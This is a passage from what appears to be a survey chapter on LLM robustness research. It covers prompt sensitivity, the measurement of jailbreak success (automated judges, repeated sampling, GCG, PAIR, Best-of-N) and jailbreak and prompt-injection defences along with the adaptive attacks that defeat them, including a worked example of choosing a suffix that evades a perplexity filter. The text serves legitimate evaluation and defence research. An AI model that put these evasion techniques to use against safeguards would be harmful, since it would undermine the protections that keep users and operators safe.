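| Model | Word errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
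| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. Their results support this for word errors. But padding did much less damage to the two commercial models than to any of the open ones, and Llama-3.1-8B was far more fragile than the rest. Letting Claude reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy, but reduced the average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points in a test with three kinds of word error.

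A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure counts any change of order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlations, which are more informative, were around 0.9 for mild changes, such as extra spaces around punctuation, and about 0.65 when quotation marks or newlines surrounded a prompt without worked examples.

Brittlebench also splits the variance in its results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to the prompt. The prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and just over a quarter for the commercial ones. But Brittlebench ran each altered question only once, so the prompt's share includes noise, and Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound. If tested on many questions like the one about opening hours, the first museum chatbot would have a prompt share of nearly 100%,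 even though phrasing has no effect on it. The figure is easier to interpret for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran with almost no randomness in choosing tokens.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring?

As in the separator tests, a rigid scoring rule may mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that this causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers once with conventional rules, such as taking the option the model gives the highest probability, and once with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

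On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart, so the range is probably a mistake.)

Rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models.

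| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a mathematics benchmark where the rule recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation for all seven models was 0.96 with either method, so a well-designed rule can work as well as a model judge.

This objection seriously challenges format search and multi-prompt evaluation. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the answer options by probability and sometimes required the reply to begin with the exact answer. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many of their tasks. The objection hardly affects RobustAlpacaEval, which used a model to compare whole replies, although that model's judgments may have been inconsistent.

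Some format failures in a test would also occur in actual use. For example, a program that accepts only a single letter will reject a correct answer written as a full sentence.

The objection also doesn't rule out sensitivity on individual questions. To check the model judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with one model answering each set. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

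This implies a large gap between the best and worst scores, although Hua and colleagues take it as evidence that templates hardly matter. When every answer is either right or wrong, the gap equals the share of questions with mixed verdicts, so it was 27 points overall and 48 points on GPQA Diamond. The models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The template averages look stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in the two-question example. With 50 questions per benchmark, the individual figures are uncertain by several points.

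### Explaining the sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the hidden states that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. If these states differ by $\Delta h$, the log-probability of the correct next token changes by approximately $\nabla_h \log p \cdot \Delta h$, so the size of the change has an approximate limit:

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

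For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 3, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.3, which changes the probability by a factor of at most about 1.35.

In the small models Liu and Chu tested, the distance between the two prompts' hidden states grew from layer to layer. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts apart. When they forced the two hidden states to be the same at one layer, sensitivity fell. Typing errors moved the hidden states further than spacing and punctuation changes did, and paraphrases moved them least.

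The explanation is incomplete. A high limit allows a large change in the output but does not cause one, and the approximation is reliable only for small distances. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled its features to length 1 but apparently not those of the language models. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, whereas the reported distance in one Llama model reached about 70.

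In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input variables and measured how these contributions changed when the prompt changed slightly. Across 50 open models, larger size, fine-tuning and worked examples were each associated with lower sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues had found that a large spread in accuracy remained despite all three. These findings are compatible because a factor can reduce sensitivity without removing it, and changes inside a model don't necessarily change its accuracy.

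### Training on several phrasings

Developers can try to reduce sensitivity by training a model on several phrasings of each example. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients from the phrasings, which lost about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradient values. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive values with that of the negative values, and averages only the values on the larger side. If the gradients for one weight are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 across three phrasings, ordinary averaging gives 0.13, while Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and gives 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by size.

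Sadrieh tested the trained models on 11 datasets from outside the training set. The main measure was the variance of each question's score across templates. It left out questions that the model failed under every template, because a model that was always wrong would otherwise look robust. For the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion weights, the new methods nearly halved this variance with only a small loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on several phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance.

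The main score in these tests was the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more consistent answer format, which is the kind of effect Hua and colleagues warn about.

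## What counts as a successful attack

A harmful request has no answer key, so attack results depend on the scoring method even more than multiple-choice results do. To measure an attack success rate (ASR), a researcher has to choose the requests, the amount of computation allowed for the search, the number of replies per request, the method for picking each reply's tokens, and the judge that scores the replies. Two papers can test the same attack on the same model and report very different rates because these choices differ.

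Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that these choices add so much noise and bias that researchers sometimes can't tell whether a new attack or defence is an improvement. They point to image recognition, where faulty tests made it unclear which defences worked. They expect the problem to be worse for language models, because the searches take more compute and people disagree about what is harmful.

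### The requests

Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. If two attacks were tested on separate samples of this size, their ASRs would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

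Some requests are also poor tests because the developer may want the model to answer them. For example, AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

### Refusal phrases

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the model's reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the attack as a success if none appear. This is fast and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes.

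Suppose a visitor uses a suffix to try to get the museum chatbot to write a haiku about rain. If the chatbot replies, "Rain is part of the water cycle. Our café is on the first floor," the software finds no refusal phrase and records a success, even though the chatbot wrote no haiku. If the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you got caught in the rain! Here is your haiku," and then writes one, the software finds "I'm sorry" and records a failure.

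False successes are a particular problem for GCG. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, rated the harmfulness of replies throughout GCG searches. The replies fell roughly into refusals, replies that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. The search made refusals rarer but hardly changed how harmful the other replies were. Checking for refusal phrases counts the incomplete and irrelevant replies as successes too.

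### Trained and prompted judges

A trained judge is a language model fine-tuned on human-labelled replies. HarmBench's classifier, for example, labels each reply yes or no. StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as a success. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the reply and written instructions for rating them. Either kind could recognise the haiku after "I'm sorry", but both make their own errors.

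Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT, which has a stricter definition of success, consistently gave lower success rates. The gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so it can affect comparisons between them.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how automated judges perform when only the style of a reply changes. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels almost every time, but the automated judges were less consistent. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original style and 36% when they read like stories. The miss rate of WildGuard, another trained judge, rose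 from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard missed no more harmful replies than before, but it wrongly flagged slightly more harmless ones.

Such errors can make equally effective attacks look different. If a share $p$ of replies is harmful, and the judge flags a share $h$ of the harmful replies and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

For HarmBench's classifier, $h$ and $f$ were 0.88 and 0.22 on the original replies and 0.64 and 0.14 on the stories. If two attacks each produce harmful replies half the time, the measured rate is 55% for the one that produces ordinary replies and 39% for the one that produces stories. These figures are rough, because each error rate comes from only 50 replies. Eiras and colleagues also found that adding misleading text to a reply could make some judges miss every harmful reply.

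Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated about 88% of o1's replies and about 79% of Claude's as safe, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge had wrongly marked more of Claude's replies than o1's as harmful.

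### A human audit of automated judges

The largest check against human labels among these studies is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests. They sent the plain requests repeatedly and also used four attacks:

- GCG
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the search
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
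- Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and collects a reply to each

StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. They scored each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and counted 3 or more as harmful. A museum chatbot that talked about rain but avoided writing the haiku would get a 2, while one that wrote part of the haiku and added caveats would get a 3. The labels measured willingness to comply, so even instructions that would not work could count as harmful.

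People rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and at most 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. Changing the cut-off score could not fix this. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge would score the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges was also unreliable, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

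These figures overstate how often judges fail on attacks in general. The audit labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and any harmful replies that StrongREJECT had missed. The audit is strong evidence that automated judges are unreliable on the flagged replies, which determine an attack's reported success.

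Correcting for these errors can change which attack looks best. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. For example, a hypothetical attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 0.2 would have a corrected rate of 18%, lower than the 25% for an attack with an ASR of 50% and a precision of 0.5. In one of their comparisons, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest.

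This correction can be too large when an attack produces several flagged replies to the same request, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of ten will be harmful 92% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

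### One reply or many

Many tests of optimised prompts use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, and judge a single reply. Deployed chatbots usually sample their tokens, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try has the same independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per try, this is 63% after 100 tries.

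The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will record a success on 63% of requests after 100 tries, even if the model never complies. This helps explain why Best-of-N's success rate fell so far after correction.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues measured the effect of extra tries by running 250 steps of GCG on each of 100 HarmBench requests and judging the replies with StrongREJECT.

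| Model | ASR with one reply | ASR with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less robust with 50. Some of the increase in measured attack success with more replies may come from errors by the judge, StrongREJECT. In the human audit, which included both models, many of the replies it flagged were harmless.

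Extra replies also take little computation to generate. One GCG step took about as much as 92 replies of 256 tokens each. Without any suffix, 1,000 tries per request produced at least one flagged reply for 65% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why tries may not be independent

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) treats tries as independent only after fixing the prompt and any hidden circumstances that affect the reply. Requests in a test set differ in how often attacks succeed, and an average success rate does not show how much. The table gives three invented test sets, each with an ASR of 1% on the first try.

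| Chance of success per try | ASR after 1 try | ASR after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% |
| 2% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 43% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% |

If each try at a request has the same fixed chance of success, the probability that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average success rate over many requests can improve much more slowly. Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones.

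Tries can also depend on one another in practice. Under greedy decoding, for example, repeating a prompt normally produces the same output. A provider may also notice a long series of nearly identical requests and block the user.

### Predicting success at many tries

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. The pass($k$) formula from the retokenisation experiments cannot do this, because it needs at least $k$ actual attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the ASR often followed the curve $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$ as the number of attempts $N$ grew. By fitting $a$ and $b$ to early results, they could forecast later ones with a tenth of the samples.

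Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar curve from assumptions about the requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From $n$ tries per request, it predicts the rate after $N$ tries:

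$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

SABER estimates $\alpha$ from how the successes are spread across the requests. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so the ASR rises slowly with more tries. If the ASR is 60% after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is $1-0.4 \times 0.1^{0.3}$, or about 80%.

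Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on the results of 100 were off by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method that treated each request's measured success rate as its true rate was off by 12.0 points. That method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, although the true chance may be 0.5% per try.

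The results also show why one try is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation did worse on the first try than suffixes from a model trained to write them. After 15 tries, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they led by 92.6% to 75.2%. However, SABER's predictions and the results used to check them both rely on automated judges, so SABER predicts how many requests will eventually produce a flagged reply, and some of those flags may be false.

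### Repeated verdicts on the same attack

An attacker who needs only one answer can count a request as a success if any try works, while someone who wants a dependable prompt needs every try to work. If a prompt works half the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries works is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten work is 0.1%.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed a stricter standard, under which an attack succeeds only if the judge returns a harmful verdict on all $k$ checks. They tested it with Best-of-N, PAIR and two other attacks on five open models. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

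The measured drop came from randomness in the judge, although they present it as evidence that jailbreaks work inconsistently. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always chose its most probable verdict, one check and ten checks gave the same ASR. At a temperature of 1, the rate for ten checks was 15 to 54 points lower than at 0. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the noise, but the judge can still repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts also biases the ASR downward, because occasional random errors lower it, as they do worst-prompt scores.

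Monteuuis and colleagues found that PAIR stayed ahead of Best-of-N however many checks they required. This is consistent with the changed ranking in the human audit, because asking the same judge again cannot reveal an error it makes consistently. The size of the drops is uncertain, since the paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. The study did not include GCG.

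### What a failed search shows

GCG can fail to find a working suffix for a request even when one exists, so its ASR is a lower bound on what a better or longer search could achieve.

A small programming error can make the bound very loose. Llama-2-7B-Chat begins every reply with a space that is its own token, so a correct GCG target has to include it. Without it, the search has to make the model skip a token that it almost always produces first. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests with and without the space in the target, counting a success if any suffix tried during the search worked. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it.

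The target phrase can have a similar effect. The same researchers measured the token-forcing loss of "Sure, here's a blog post" after a harmless request for one. The loss varied widely between models, and several models with extra safety training gave this opening a very low probability. A search that fails to produce "Sure, here" may therefore show only that the model usually starts its answers differently.

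Beyer, Scholten and colleagues searched, without a target phrase, for suffixes that made the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, then sampled 50 replies. After five steps against Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an attack success rate of 64%, compared with 46% for the usual target. It did worse than the usual target against the model with circuit breakers, so no single objective was the strongest test of every model.

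Comparisons between attacks also depend on their budgets. GCG looks inefficient because its default budget is large, but it often succeeds well before using it all. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget, as *Claudini* did, or the same success rate.

If 100 independent tries on a request all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success per try is below about 3%. A chance of 0.5% would still produce 100 failures in a row 61% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 tries would then succeed at least once 99% of the time. This 3% limit applies only to the procedure tested, so it does not cover attackers who use a different search, including one designed around a particular defence.

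### What makes two rates comparable

To reduce these problems, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues propose using full benchmarks for a paper's main claims and small subsets for early experiments. They also want researchers to use several judges and have people check about 100 replies for each new attack or defence. Papers on defences should report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score.

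They acknowledge that larger tests could be too expensive for small research groups and that 50 requests may be enough to reveal a large effect. That is a good reason to allow small studies, but it doesn't help with claims that rest on a difference of a few points. Before comparing two attack success rates, a reader needs to know the following about each:

- the requests, how many there were, and whether the search or the defence's training used any of them
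- the model version, numerical precision, system prompt and chat template
- the attacker's access, the target text, and the search budget in model evaluations or total computation
- the number of prompts and replies tried per request, and whether one success was enough
- the decoding method and its temperature
- the judge's version, instructions, cut-off score and temperature, and how many verdicts it gave on each reply
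- the judge's error rates against human labels on replies from the same attack and model
- the success rate of the plain requests under the same conditions
- the confidence interval

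## Defences and the attacks built to test them

A defence can screen or rewrite the prompt, compare the model's replies to several altered copies of it, or change the model itself. It may also reject ordinary users' harmless messages, make answers worse or slow the service down. Researchers usually test a defence on existing attacks first. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

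### Filtering improbable text

A perplexity filter looks for text as improbable as a GCG suffix. It computes the average log loss per token of a prompt with $n$ tokens and rejects the prompt if the average is above a threshold $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) > T$$

A filter that averages log loss over the whole prompt can miss a short adversarial suffix if the request is long. Suppose ordinary text has a log loss of 3 per token and a 20-token suffix has 9. The average is 6 when the suffix follows a 20-token request, but only about 3.5 when it follows a 200-token request. A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the prompt into short chunks and rejecting the whole prompt if any chunk has a high average.

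Jain and colleagues set the thresholds just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. On five models, both kinds of filter caught nearly every prompt with a GCG suffix. The plain filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 9%. The researchers considered this too many for a filter that blocks everything it flags, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

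The high detection rate is weak evidence of security, because GCG's objective did not include the filter. Suppose a search against the museum chatbot has found two suffixes, and the filter's threshold is 5.

| Suffix | Loss on the target reply | Log loss of the suffix text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 |

GCG chooses A, and the filter blocks it. B would pass the filter and still give the target reply a probability of 0.45, but a test with plain GCG never includes it. An adaptive attacker minimises a weighted sum of the two columns. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A scores 1.35 and B scores 1.12, so the search chooses B.

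Jain and colleagues ran GCG with a loss that combined the attack objective with perplexity, but it struggled to lower both at once. At the largest perplexity weight at which the attack still had any effect, only 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped the attacker somewhat. They concluded that the filter withstood the optimisers of 2023, but warned that better ones might defeat it. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion later produced readable prompts that passed a perplexity filter with no loss of attack success, so the earlier failure was due more to GCG's weak search than to the filter's strength.

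### Rewriting the prompt

A defence can try to destroy the adversarial suffix and keep the request, instead of rejecting a suspicious prompt. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. They also tested retokenisation, in which the tokenizer skipped 40% of its merges at random.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
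|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't make Alpaca safe, because Alpaca rarely refused harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse, partly because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it.

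An attacker can try to defeat a paraphraser by searching for a prompt whose paraphrase is itself an adversarial string. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, output all ten tokens of such a string. The search needed the paraphraser's weights, which the operator of a commercial service can keep secret.

Retokenisation was a weaker defence, and it lowered Vicuna's win rate on ordinary instructions from 54% to 48%. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to Vicuna from 6% to 11%, which fits other evidence that unusual token splits weaken refusals. For an adaptive test, the researchers used a suffix of single characters separated by spaces, which retokenisation cannot split much further. This suffix did no better than the original, but the test was not demanding because they had optimised the suffix without retokenisation.

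### Voting over altered copies

GCG suffixes are fragile, and changing a small share of their characters at random often cuts the success rate by more than a factor of ten. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly alters, say, 10% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies with the majority label.

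Suppose a suffix survives the alteration in 30% of copies, independently of one another. With five copies, the attack wins the vote if it survives in at least three:

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16$$

The vote therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success from 30% to about 16% with five copies and about 8% with 11. But if a suffix survives in 60% of copies, voting raises the chance to 68% with five copies and 75% with 11, so an adaptive attacker should look for a suffix that survives in more than half of the copies.

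The calculation also assumes that each individual suffix survives 30% of alterations. If three suffixes in ten survive every alteration and the other seven survive none, the average is still 30%, but adding copies will not reduce it.

With two copies, SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, the attack in which a language model rewords the request, because altering a few characters does not change what a readable prompt means. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

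Each additional copy requires another reply from the model, and the alterations also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, accuracy on questions about physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama-2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and proposes alterations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

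Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM with an adaptive attack. GCG cannot compute gradients through the defence's random character changes, so they optimised suffixes against a stand-in that averages over altered tokens, then tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is modest evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, since suffixes fitted to the stand-in may not transfer to the real defence.

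SmoothLLM's formula for the probability that it stops an attack assumes that the attacker's suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the suffix works with fewer than $k$ changed characters and always fails with $k$ or more. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on Vicuna and Llama-2 and found that attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper's own formula allows an attack to survive $k$ changes with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and guarantees less protection as $\varepsilon$ grows. Neither guarantee holds for a suffix that violates its assumption, and an adaptive attacker would look for such a suffix.

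### Deletion checks with a guarantee

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, give a guarantee that holds however the attacker found the suffix. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each deletion. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

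Suppose the museum uses a filter for off-topic requests and sets $d$ to 20. A visitor asks for a haiku about rain and adds a 12-token suffix that fools the filter. After 12 deletions, only the original request remains. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check rejects the message. For any request $x$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens:

$$\text{the filter flags } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{erase-and-check flags } x \,\Vert\, s$$

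The filter therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as it does without one. Without an attack, it caught 92% of harmful requests on AdvBench when Llama 2 served as the filter and 100% when a small classifier did. The classifier's 120 test requests came from the same benchmark as its training data, so it might miss more requests of other kinds.

The guarantee covers only added tokens, not reworded requests or requests that the filter misses even when nothing is added. Kumar and colleagues extend it to a block of tokens inserted anywhere and to single tokens scattered through the prompt, but the scattered case takes much more computation. Deleting up to six tokens from the end of a 30-token prompt gives six shortened versions, while deleting up to six from anywhere gives 768,211. Even with the small classifier, protection against six scattered tokens took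 about 28 seconds per prompt.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. In the suffix version, erase-and-check wrongly rejected up to about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with the classifier. Some false alarms follow from the method itself, as when a visitor writes "Tell me a joke about the dinosaur hall" and one of the shortened versions is "Tell me a joke", which the museum's filter should flag as off-topic. A faster variant that checks a random 30% of the versions caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the classifier, but it loses the guarantee.

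Other methods certify robustness to other kinds of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) classifies many randomly shortened versions of a text and states its certificate in edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies small random samples of the prompt and certifies robustness to a certain number of changed tokens. If an attacker has changed two tokens out of 20, a sample of five tokens misses both 55% of the time, and a sample of ten only 24% of the time. Smaller samples therefore strengthen the guarantee, but they give the classifier less text to judge.

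### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training adds attacks, paired with the desired replies, to the training data. It is the standard defence for image classifiers, but GCG is too slow to generate new suffixes throughout training, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people. After this training, GCG suffixes still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, and the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell by one to four points. When the training also lowered the probability of harmful replies, the model repeated a single word. None of this training included an optimised suffix, so the experiment shows little about what full adversarial training could achieve.

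*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, which change the model's activations rather than target particular attacks. Training changes the activations that accompany harmful text until they no longer resemble those of the original model. A second part of the training preserves normal behaviour. Leaving refusals out of that part made the model more robust but less capable.

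The circuit breakers paper claimed high robustness even against attackers who adjust the input embeddings directly. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack and reached a 100% success rate. This refutes the claim about embeddings, but a user who can only send text cannot run this attack. GCG, which searches over text, rarely succeeded against circuit breakers in the tests by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues.

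SecAlign protects against prompt injection by training a model on examples of planted instructions. This training does not appear to make the model less useful on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that Meta-SecAlign-70B completed 73% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model it came from. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the benchmark's fixed attacks. However, *Claudini* showed that a well-designed token search could make the model output a planted word every time.

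### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the defences add protective text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful replies. Another three train the model: circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign and the related method StruQ. Four are separate filters that look for malicious text. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden test. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant still takes the same actions, it is probably following instructions in planted text.

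The table covers the defences that the researchers tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the adaptive results for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard piece of planted text. In the adaptive search, a language model kept rewriting the planted text using feedback from the defended system.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
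|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini, but the search still succeeded in most cases. PIGuard was the most effective defence against the search, though the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence.

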